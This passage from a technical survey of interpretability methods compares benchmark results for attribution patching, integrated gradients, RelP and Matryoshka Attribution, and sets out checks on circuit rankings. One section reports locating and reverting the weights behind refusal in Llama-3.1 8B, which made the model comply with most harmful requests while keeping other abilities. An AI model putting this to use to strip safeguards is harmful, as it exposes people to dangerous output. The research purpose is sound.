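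Another option is to set a target and report the smallest circuit that reaches it. The choice of target can determine the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) applies one attribution method, IG-inputs with five steps, to two versions of GPT-2 small. One had ordinary additional training, and the other had training that made it robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The table shows how many edges each version needed on the indirect-object task.

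| Faithfulness target | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but the robust model has the smaller one at 90% and 95%. On Elimadi's logarithmic plot, the ordinary model has the better area under the curve, 0.87 to 0.60. This experiment compares models, but the same reversal could happen between two methods on one model. Some apparent ties may come from the coarse grid of circuit sizes, since a model listed at 1,000 edges might have needed only 600.

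A curve showing faithfulness at every size lets readers choose the part that matters to them, and no single number can replace it. If a summary is necessary, it is best to choose the metric and the target before seeing the results.

### Controls

A random ranking shows what score to expect by chance. Mueller and colleagues give every edge a random score between −1 and 1 and average the results of three such rankings. A fast method such as attribution patching is a useful second control, because a slower method should beat it by enough to justify the extra computation.

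Exact activation patching measures one edge at a time, while the test removes many together, so it does not set an upper limit on performance. It is also slow, which can put it at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples for this reason, and they left out any method that took more than a week. A comparison should therefore report how many examples and passes each method used.

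A fair comparison requires tuning every method with equal care, because a new method with carefully chosen settings can beat an old one that still uses its defaults. For the Matryoshka comparison, Arora and colleagues retuned the existing methods instead of copying their published scores.

### Recovering a known circuit

All of these metrics measure a circuit's effect on the output. A stronger check is whether the method finds the right edges, which requires a model with a known circuit. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of such models. Mueller and colleagues followed its approach to train a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, to do the indirect-object task through a simplified circuit they specified in advance.

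The metric here is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores should average 0.5. Suppose two circuit edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit edge has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

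AUROC reflects both the circuit edges a method finds and those it misses, because ranking a circuit edge low reduces the score. But AUROC can be high even when the top-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges, ten of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 irrelevant edges above all ten and the other 940 below them. AUROC is then 940/990 ≈ 0.95, even though a circuit built from the method's top 50 edges would contain no correct ones.

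The random control in MIB averaged 0.44 on this model instead of 0.5, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths between methods may be due to chance. MIB also has only one such model, and its circuit is simpler than those in ordinary language models. A high AUROC shows that a method can recover a circuit of this kind, so it complements the tests on larger models but can't replace them.

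### Held-out data

Scores should be evaluated on different data from the data used to produce them. Researchers compute or train scores on MIB's training set, choose settings on the validation set, and use the public test set for quick experiments. Leaderboard results come from a private test set of the same size as the public one. For the indirect-object task, the splits differ in names, objects, places, and sentence templates.

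Held-out data matter most for methods with many trainable parameters, such as learned masks. Attribution patching has no parameters to train, but its user still chooses the number of examples, the baseline and whether to take absolute values. Trying many combinations of these choices on the test set and reporting the best one would inflate its result too.

Small test sets make it hard to distinguish methods that perform similarly. MIB's multiple-choice task has 50 public test examples. If a circuit gets 90% of them right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. In their subject–verb experiments, Arora and colleagues computed attribution scores on 300 pairs for each kind of sentence and evaluated them on only 40.

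The last choice is how to combine tasks. One task with a very high CPR can dominate a plain average, so MIB's leaderboard also passes each value through a sigmoid before averaging. Suppose one method has a CPR of 2.5 on one task and 0 on another, while a second method has a CPR of 1 on both. The first method ranks higher on the plain average (1.25 against 1), but the second ranks higher after the sigmoid (0.73 against 0.71).

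## What the benchmarks have found

No method comes first on every test. Averaging gradients along a path clearly helps find the edges that promote an answer, but it helps far less when a circuit has to match the full model. Some methods also lead in the published averages because of only one or two tasks.

### IG-inputs in the first MIB results

Mueller and colleagues reported in 2025 that IG-inputs, run with five steps, had the best average on both of MIB's metrics, CPR (higher is better) and CMD (lower is better). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the same methods on MIB's private test set. The table compares three ways of scoring edges, all with counterfactual values as the baseline. AP is attribution patching, and the last row is the plain average of the rows above it.

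| Task and model | CMD: AP | CMD: IG-inputs | CMD: IG-activations | CPR: AP | CPR: IG-inputs | CPR: IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
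| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Science, easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| Science, easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
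| Science, hard, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

On CPR, IG-inputs beats attribution patching in all 11 rows. It also beats IG-activations in nine, with one tie and one loss. These results are a good reason to use IG-inputs, despite its extra steps, to find the edges that push a model towards an answer.

The CMD averages are much closer, and removing one or two rows can change their order. Without the indirect-object task on Qwen, attribution patching, which uses one gradient, averages 0.068, slightly better than IG-inputs at 0.073. IG-activations does badly only on Llama's science questions. Without those two rows, it averages 0.041 and IG-inputs averages 0.047. Differences this small mean little, especially on the multiple-choice task, which has 50 test questions.

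On the indirect-object task with Qwen, attribution patching's CPR of 0.26 is no better than a random ranking's, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than the random score of 0.72. Attribution patching may have found edges that matter but often got the direction of their effect wrong. This would hurt CPR more because only the CPR ranking uses the sign.

These figures may not all come from the same test data. Arad and colleagues label their CMD scores as private-test results, but the scores for existing methods match those in the original MIB paper to two decimal places.

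### Recovering a known circuit

The order of the methods changes again on the small InterpBench model, where the correct edges are known. The score is AUROC, the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside it.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| IG-activations, edges | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, edges, mean baseline | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, edges, optimal-ablation baseline | 0.77 |
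| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, edges, counterfactual baseline | 0.73 |
| IG-inputs, edges | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| IG-inputs, nodes | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 |
| Exact activation patching, edges | 0.28 |

IG-inputs, the best method on average elsewhere, does no better here than attribution patching. IG-activations ranks first, but the result comes from one small model, and differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

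The result for exact patching is the strangest, since exact patching measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they ran exact patching on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the score. Attribution patching also treats edges separately, so that limitation can't explain why the estimate scores higher than the exact measurement. Using too few examples would usually pull a ranking towards chance, not far below it. Reversing the exact ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, almost the same as attribution patching's 0.73. A flipped sign in this model's scores would produce that pattern, but this is only a guess.

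On the larger models, exact patching was practical in three cases. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, it had the best scores of the original methods on both metrics, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. On Qwen, it did worse than attribution patching, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.15 on the indirect-object task and 0.36 against 0.07 on multiple choice. The small sample is a more plausible cause of the Qwen results. Whatever the cause, a method's success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that it will work on another model.

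Considering many edges at once did not guarantee the best score either. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask for all edges together, had a CMD of 0.03 on the indirect-object task in both GPT-2 and Qwen. On Qwen's multiple-choice task, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.08 for IG-inputs. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to train a mask for every edge.

### Nodes, edges and baselines

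Circuits of edges did much better than circuits of nodes. The table gives averages over the same 11 combinations of task and model.

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| IG-inputs, edges | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| IG-inputs, nodes | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Mueller and colleagues attribute the gap to the way MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. The gap therefore doesn't show that node scores are less accurate.

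There are exceptions on CPR, where node circuits sometimes scored higher than edge circuits. On the multiple-choice task, IG-inputs scored 1.87 with nodes and 1.05 with edges in Llama, and 1.71 and 1.64 in Gemma. The Llama node circuits strengthened the right answer more than the edge circuits did, but they resembled the full model less, with a CMD of 0.33 compared with 0.14. On Llama's science questions, both node methods had a CPR of 0.26, the level of a random ranking.

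The baseline mattered more than the number of steps. When attribution patching for edges used mean activations instead of counterfactual ones, its average CMD worsened from 0.08 to 0.19. Optimal ablation, tested in three cases, did about as badly as the mean. This is probably because MIB's evaluation also uses counterfactual values. The InterpBench scores support this explanation. They use AUROC, which compares the ranking with the known circuit without ablating anything, and the mean and optimal baselines scored slightly higher than the counterfactual one.

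Information flow routes, a method Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita published in 2024, uses neither gradients nor counterfactuals. It scores an edge highly when the vector one node writes closely resembles the vector the next node reads. Its average CMD was 0.61, not far from the random average of 0.72, and it did worse than random in three of the 11 cases. Similarity between the two vectors is apparently a poor guide to which edges a task needs.

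### What the shared task added

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, held a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Two of the teams looked for better ways to use existing scores instead of devising a new gradient formula.

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods. One entry averaged the edge scores from attribution patching, IG-inputs and IG-activations. Another started edge pruning from the IG-inputs scores instead of learning the mask from scratch. A hybrid entry averaged these edge-pruning scores with the other three sets.

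Nikankin and colleagues kept the IG scores and changed how they selected edges:

1. They resampled the training data many times and recalculated each edge's score. If an edge helped the right answer in some resamples and hurt it in others, they removed it.
2. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the largest absolute scores.
3. They chose the final set of edges with integer linear programming, which searches for the best whole circuit instead of adding one edge at a time.

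Arad and colleagues report these scores for the three cases that both teams entered.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2: CPR / CMD | Indirect object, Qwen: CPR / CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Average of three methods | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Edge pruning, started from IG-inputs | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
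| Hybrid of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Filtering and new selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Compared with IG-inputs, the hybrid raised CPR by 31% on GPT-2, by 15% on Qwen's indirect-object task and by 3% on multiple choice. Exact patching had already reached 2.30 on GPT-2, so the gain over the best earlier result there was only 6%. Averaging can also lower the score. On multiple choice, the average of three methods scored 0.79 because two of them were much weaker than IG-inputs. The hybrid requires edge pruning and three sets of attribution scores. Mondorf and colleagues submitted no results for Gemma or Llama.

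The filtering entry covered nine cases, including the larger models. It beat IG-inputs on CPR in seven of them, but the average rose only from 1.68 to 1.74. Arad and colleagues single out its CMD scores as especially strong and suggest that removing inconsistent edges acts as regularisation. But in eight of the nine cases, its CMD was within 0.01 of that for IG-inputs. In the ninth, multiple choice on Llama, it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for IG-inputs. Because the entry combined all three changes, we can't tell from its scores how much the filtering contributed.

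Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. Their method had a CPR of 2.24 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen. Exact patching showed a similar drop.

### RelP on neurons and on MIB

RelP's evaluation compared its scores with the results of exact patching, and GIM's evaluation replaced input words with blanks. Both test whether the scores identify components or input words that affect the output, but a set of high-scoring components may still make a poor circuit.

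In their paper on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step IG-activations on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B. They used four sentence patterns, from "The parents" to longer ones such as "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun comes between the subject and its verb. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average.

RelP's circuits came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 MLP neurons. Llama has roughly 459,000 at every token position. IG-activations needed more neurons to do as well. RelP also took one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues count ten for IG-activations, which would take more if every layer needs its own ten.

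RelP kept its advantage on unpaired data, with either mean or zero ablation. It also kept it for MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP helped slightly with features from sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, but not with features from those trained on the residual stream. Circuits made of connections between neurons had to be far larger. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

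These results are strong evidence for RelP over IG-activations on neurons, at least for this task and model. They don't show whether RelP beats integrated gradients in general, because the neuron comparison left out IG-inputs and conductance. IG-inputs had the better average in MIB.

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on MIB's Llama tasks. Their CMD scores don't support their claim that the results confirmed RelP as the benchmark's best attribution method.

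| Task | Attribution patching | IG-inputs | IG-activations | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Science, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Science, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

RelP and attribution patching have the same average when rounded, but attribution patching is slightly ahead before rounding (0.080 to 0.084). Arora and colleagues describe RelP as best on three tasks and second-best on the other two. However, RelP ties for best on two of those three and leads alone only on the hard science questions. On the easy science questions, two methods beat it.

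The comparison also slightly favoured RelP, because Arora and colleagues tried the modified gradient in both attribution patching and IG-inputs and reported whichever version did better, but used the published scores for the older methods. They reported no CPR for RelP, so this test doesn't show whether RelP is better than IG-inputs at finding the components that promote an answer.

The difference between the two benchmarks may come from the kind of component each one uses. MIB's edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, and attribution patching already gets a near-perfect CMD on two of the five Llama tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons is harder, and the better gradient may only help there. Nobody has tested this directly by running both methods on both kinds of component with the same metric.

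### Matryoshka Attribution's lead

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution was first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Matryoshka led in every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. The leaderboard still accepts new entries, so the ranking may have changed.

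A value as far above 1 as 5.6 means that the method is very good at finding edges that promote an answer, not that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

Arora and colleagues retuned the competing methods only for nodes. They tried integrated gradients with 5, 10 and 30 steps, and added exact patching, AttnLRP, GIM, two versions of RelP and two mask methods to the comparison. The largest margins are for edges, where they did no retuning and compared Matryoshka only with published results for IG-inputs and uniform gradient sampling.

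Arora and colleagues tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each rival, the test ranks the differences in CPR across tasks by size, then checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. For a win on all 12 tasks, the two-sided p-value is 2/2¹², or about 0.0005. They then corrected for the number of rivals. Matryoshka's lead was significant against every method they tested, for both nodes and edges.

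The test treats the tasks as independent, although several share a model or are nearly the same task, such as addition and subtraction. It also doesn't show whether CPR is the right metric. Matryoshka's lead on compactness was small or absent. The contrast between CPR and compactness was stronger for the rival mask methods. When trained for one circuit size, they produced circuits with high CPR that were less compact than those from attribution patching.

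Two other results make it less likely that Matryoshka only exploits the metric. It ranks the same two Llama attention heads (head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16) near the top for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Earlier research on arithmetic had already identified these heads.

The other result comes from attributing behaviour to weights instead of activations. Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes that make the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They restored the highest-scoring 1% of weights to their values in the base model, then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests and how well it kept its other abilities. The alternative attribution method was expected gradients, a form of integrated gradients that takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each example.

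| Version | Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Held-out harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.6 | 27.1 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Weights chosen by expected gradients | 59.5 | 95.8 | 47.5 | 76.5 |
| Weights chosen by Matryoshka | 84.0 | 99.3 | 71.7 | 79.5 |

Both methods found weights that matter for refusal, but Matryoshka's selection did much less damage to instruction following. Matryoshka trained on prompts and a scorer from StrongREJECT, so its StrongREJECT score is partly a result of that training. The ability tests weren't used in training, and inflating the logit difference can't raise a method's score on them.

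### Methods disagree mainly about MLP layers

Arora and colleagues also compared how the methods rank components. For each pair of methods, they calculated the rank correlation separately for attention heads and MLP layers, then averaged it over the MIB tasks. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka did, but their rankings of MLP layers were clearly different from Matryoshka's.

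Exact patching, expected gradients, AttnLRP and the mask methods agreed with Matryoshka. These methods work in very different ways, and exact patching uses no gradients or training. Their agreement suggests that the weaker methods are wrong about MLP layers, and that Matryoshka's ranking isn't just an oddity of its training.

The finding also fits the earlier comparisons with exact patching, in which attribution patching was more accurate for attention heads than for some MLP layers. Fast and slow methods may therefore give similar results in a study limited to attention heads, but the choice between them is likely to matter if the study includes MLP layers.

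AttnLRP's place in the group is surprising because holding the attention weights constant worked better than AttnLRP on BERT. Those tests scored input words in a small model, so they may be weak evidence about components in larger ones. Expected gradients needs one backward pass per example and, averaged over enough examples, estimates the same quantity as IG-inputs.

### Conductance is still missing

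Arora and colleagues complained in January 2026 that conductance was neglected, and their complaint still applies to the benchmarks in this section. MIB's original results, the shared task's tables and the list of methods tuned and tested in the Matryoshka paper do not include conductance.

Arora and colleagues write in an appendix to the Matryoshka paper that conductance and the node version of IG-inputs "seem to strongly agree" on MIB, but they give no score for conductance there. They take the agreement to mean that activations change at a fairly steady rate as one prompt blends into the other.

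That is one possible reason, but a nearly constant gradient would have the same effect. The two methods could also differ noticeably on individual prompts and still produce similar rankings when averaged over hundreds of them.

If the agreement between IG-inputs and conductance holds, IG-inputs' node scores on MIB are a fair guide to how conductance would do there. However, the remark concerns attention heads and whole MLP layers. A single neuron can switch on partway along the path, which is when the two formulas are most likely to differ. The subject–verb tests on neurons did not include conductance.

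## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

A ranking of components depends on the ablation, the prompts and the scoring method, as well as on the model. To find out how much the first three matter, a researcher can change one at a time and check how much of the ranking stays the same.

### Change the ablation and the metric

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation. Seth and colleagues cite that work as their reason for reporting several scores per circuit, and add that changing the ablation can even reverse the order of methods. Their own results include such reversals. They ran six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and scored each circuit twice, replacing values outside the circuit first with counterfactual ones and then with zeros.

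| Method | Counterfactual values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IG-inputs | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| IG-inputs with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Learned mask (IBCircuit) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The three gradient methods tie in the first test and differ widely in the second. Contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part during a forward pass, moves from fourth place to first. These results come from one seed, one task and one small model. Elsewhere in the paper, an example run of IG-inputs on the same model and task scored 0.97 and 0.33 instead of 1.00 and 0.70, presumably because the settings or examples differed.

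If a method ranks the same under two ablations, its rank does not depend on which of them the researcher chose. If its rank changes, the researcher should report both results and say which ablation fits the question. The same applies to the choice of metric, which reversed the order of the two models in Elimadi's comparison.

### Recompute the scores on other prompts

The basic check on the data is to draw a second sample of prompts, recompute the scores and compare the two circuits. The Jaccard index measures their overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 components each that share 15 have an index of 15/25 = 0.6.

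Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a harder version of this check, in which every prompt gets its own circuit:

1. Score all the components on each of 1,000 prompts, and keep the top 10% for each prompt.
2. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of those 1,000 circuits.
3. Measure how much of each prompt's circuit the task's circuit covers.

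They did this for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the median coverage.

| Components | IG-inputs | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

A stricter rule that counts only components found in every prompt's circuit lowers the average coverage for heads and MLP layers under IG-inputs to 38.5%. For neurons, coverage is less than 2% even if the rule requires them to appear in only 75% of the circuits.

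The neuron figures are low but higher than chance would produce. If each prompt selected a random tenth of the neurons, practically none would recur in half of the circuits. Removing the few that did recur reduced the models' accuracy by about half its original level, on top of the loss from removing a random set of the same size.

Coverage may be low because the model uses different neurons for different prompts, which is plausible when the prompts are science questions on many subjects, or because the scores for single prompts are noisy. Patching a sample of neurons exactly, on individual prompts, would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a ranking averaged over 1,000 prompts describes very little of what happens on any one of them, so a study of neurons should report how much the ranking varies between prompts.

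High coverage does not prove that components are important. For a Boolean logic task, circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent, but removing them did little more damage than removing random components. The check must therefore include a random set for comparison.

### Try the circuit on another task

A circuit can be consistent and important because every task needs it. To test for this, Li and Subramani removed each of the six tasks' circuits in turn and measured the damage to every task. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing each of the other five. If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 59 when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 1 point, and the name "addition circuit" would be misleading.

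For heads and MLP layers, the average gap was 0.7 points with IG-inputs and 5.4 with RelP. For neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8. Researchers therefore have to choose between consistent circuits made of heads and MLP layers and specific circuits made of neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders did not remove this trade-off in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

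The overlap between circuits explains most of the low specificity. With IG-inputs, circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 whole MLP layers and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task.

Part of the result may come from the ablation. Li and Subramani computed their scores from counterfactual pairs but tested the circuits by setting components to zero, which also removes whatever an MLP layer does for other tasks. They report that their conclusions hold with mean ablation, but mean ablation also removes more than the difference between two prompts. A test with counterfactual values could show more specificity, but it would not change the overlap between the circuits, because the overlap depends only on the scores.

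Overlap may also come from the model itself rather than from an error in the method. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general-purpose components because this helps them generalise. Some components were still task-specific. When the researchers removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

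How much specificity a study needs depends on its claim. Someone who wants to show that the model needs certain components for addition can ignore the other tasks, but someone who plans to edit those components without harming anything else has to check those tasks too.

### Check that the higher score belongs to the better circuit

Researchers often run a method several times and keep the circuit with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this selects the best circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts reproduced fewer of the model's own answers on another 100.

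Faithfulness here means a low KL divergence from the full model's predictions. Geng and colleagues tried three replacements for the signals outside the circuit when scoring faithfulness, but always used activations from other prompts of the same task when counting matching answers. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on four tasks in pretrained language models, with 30 runs of each method per task.

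| Method | Other prompts | Mean | Zero | Average loss, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| IG-inputs | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Learned mask (Edge-SP) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how many fewer answers the wrongly preferred circuit reproduced. Although the misranking rate was 24%, the loss was only 1.1 points, or about three of the 300 answers that Geng and colleagues collected for a typical circuit. The circuits from IG-inputs matched the model on 98% of the indirect-object answers on average, so many pairs were nearly tied and chance alone could reverse their order.

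Some reversals also arise because divergence compares probabilities, while matching answers compares only the most likely answer. Suppose the model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 on each of two prompts. Circuit A gives that answer 0.6 both times, so it always agrees with the model. Circuit B gives it 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.49 on the second, so it agrees only once. The average divergence is 0.23 for A and 0.19 for B, so B is more faithful by that measure. Both measurements are valid, but a researcher who cares about which answer the circuit gives should count matches.

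Geng and colleagues instead blame what they call context distortion. An ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain in the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it still works with the replacement values, not because it contains the mechanism. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the original values of some of the excluded connections. This corrected the order on both sets of prompts in 96 pairs. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

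This is good evidence that the replacement values influence the ranking, but weaker evidence that they cause most of the errors, because the search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and counted the pair as repaired if any of them worked. To interpret the 96, we would also need to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

Geng and colleagues found larger losses when they altered published circuits by swapping some components for ones the circuits had excluded. On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ablating with values from other prompts misranked 4.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points. Ablating with zeros misranked 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the standard for a better circuit was also an ablation with values from other prompts, which gave an advantage to the test that used similar values. The results therefore show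 that the two ablations disagree strongly, but not, independently, which one is right.

Researchers can treat small differences in faithfulness as ties. If several runs give similar scores, they can report the components the runs share instead of choosing one run as the best.

### Avoid judging a method by its own assumptions

The same problem affects most benchmark results. On MIB, the attribution patching scores and the test of the resulting circuit both rely on counterfactual values. A high score shows that the estimates were accurate enough to select a working circuit, but not that counterfactual replacement was the right way to look for the mechanism, because the search and the test both assume it was.

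The test is more circular when it also shares a metric with the score. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that IG-inputs with KL divergence directly optimises the quantity that studies often use to judge the circuit afterwards. Testing the circuit with a different ablation and a different metric removes part of the circularity, but every ablation still puts the model into a state that it may never reach by itself.

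Researchers can check a ranking on models whose circuits are known, and they can use the same models to check the faithfulness score itself. Geng and colleagues did this with ten InterpBench models. In one model, under zero ablation, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the true one in 72% of comparisons. On average, the altered circuits that won reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the true one. This failure gives little reason to trust the score on models whose circuits are unknown.

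Reproducing a model's behaviour does not prove that a method has found the mechanism, even in a model built around a single known mechanism. In all ten models, the circuits discovered with IG-inputs matched the model's answers, on average, at least as often as the true circuits of the same size did, and in nine they did slightly better.

The "true" circuit also depends on how it is defined. One InterpBench circuit has 30 edges when copied from its published graph. But the original test keeps whole components, so an equivalent set of edges must include all the outgoing edges of those components, 587 in total. A method that finds one version could look wrong when judged against the other.

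Finally, these models are probably easier than real ones. With values from other prompts, Geng and colleagues found 8.7% of pairs misranked in the InterpBench models and 18.0% in the pretrained ones. The gap has several possible causes, since the tasks and models differ, but it is a reason not to assume that success on a built circuit carries over to pretrained models.

### Compare with a method outside the patching family

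Agreement between two patching methods may only mean that they share an error. Zhang and colleagues offer a comparison that uses no counterfactual prompts to produce its ranking. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, starts from the idea that rewording a prompt should not change which parts of the model do the work:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights.
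2. Average the gradients over the paraphrases of each prompt, which dampens the effect of wording.
3. For the attention heads in a layer, and separately for its MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, does this.
4. Score each component by its share of those directions, multiplied by how well the gradients in its part of the layer agree across prompts.

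The paper describes its circuits as consistent across wordings. One measure behind this claim divides the typical distance between the gradients of two paraphrases by the typical distance between those of two different prompts, so a low ratio means that wording matters little. In GPT-2 small, the ratio ranged from 0.13 on a version of subject–verb agreement to 0.81 on a task about coloured objects, and was 0.57 on the indirect-object task. Since the ratio compares gradients rather than rankings, the direct check would be to compute the ranking from two separate sets of paraphrases and compare the results.

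Spectral analysis is a useful check on IG-inputs because the two methods calculate their scores very differently. Earlier researchers identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit through detailed manual study. The ten heads that score highest under spectral analysis are all among those 26, as are the ten that score highest under IG-inputs, so both methods support the top of the ranking.

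The rankings differ further down. Average precision, which is higher when a ranking places the 26 heads early, was 0.69 for spectral analysis and 0.86 to 0.89 for attribution patching and its integrated versions. A random ranking would score about 0.18. Spectral analysis mostly missed heads that detect repeated names. This comparison may favour patching methods, because the researchers who compiled the list of heads relied on patching. Zhang and colleagues also used patching to compare the rankings on their other tasks, so only the scores are independent of patching.

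Their experiments also show that whole heads can be specific to a task, at least in GPT-2 small. Nine components raised the model's preference for the right answer on all twelve tasks, while a set of six helped only with the indirect-object task. The separation was not perfect, because the same six lowered the score on the coloured-objects task by 0.53.

Disagreement about the top-ranked components is a bad result in this kind of comparison. Li and Subramani found substantial disagreement even between two methods that both use counterfactual pairs. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP layers from IG-inputs and RelP had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. That is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets that each contain a tenth of the model's components would have an index of about 0.05. But the IG-inputs circuits for two different tasks overlapped even more, with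 an index of 0.56. Anyone who interprets individual components should therefore start with the ones that both methods select, and check the others with exact patching.

### Test the components as a set

A ranking can pass every check so far and still select components that work badly together. Suppose the output is h₁h₂ + 0.7h₃ + 0.7h₄, and all four units are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching one unit at a time gives exact effects of 1 each for h₁ and h₂ and 0.7 each for h₃ and h₄.

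| Circuit | Output |
|---|---|
| h₁, the unit with the joint highest score | 0 |
| h₃ | 0.7 |
| h₁ and h₂, the top two | 1 |
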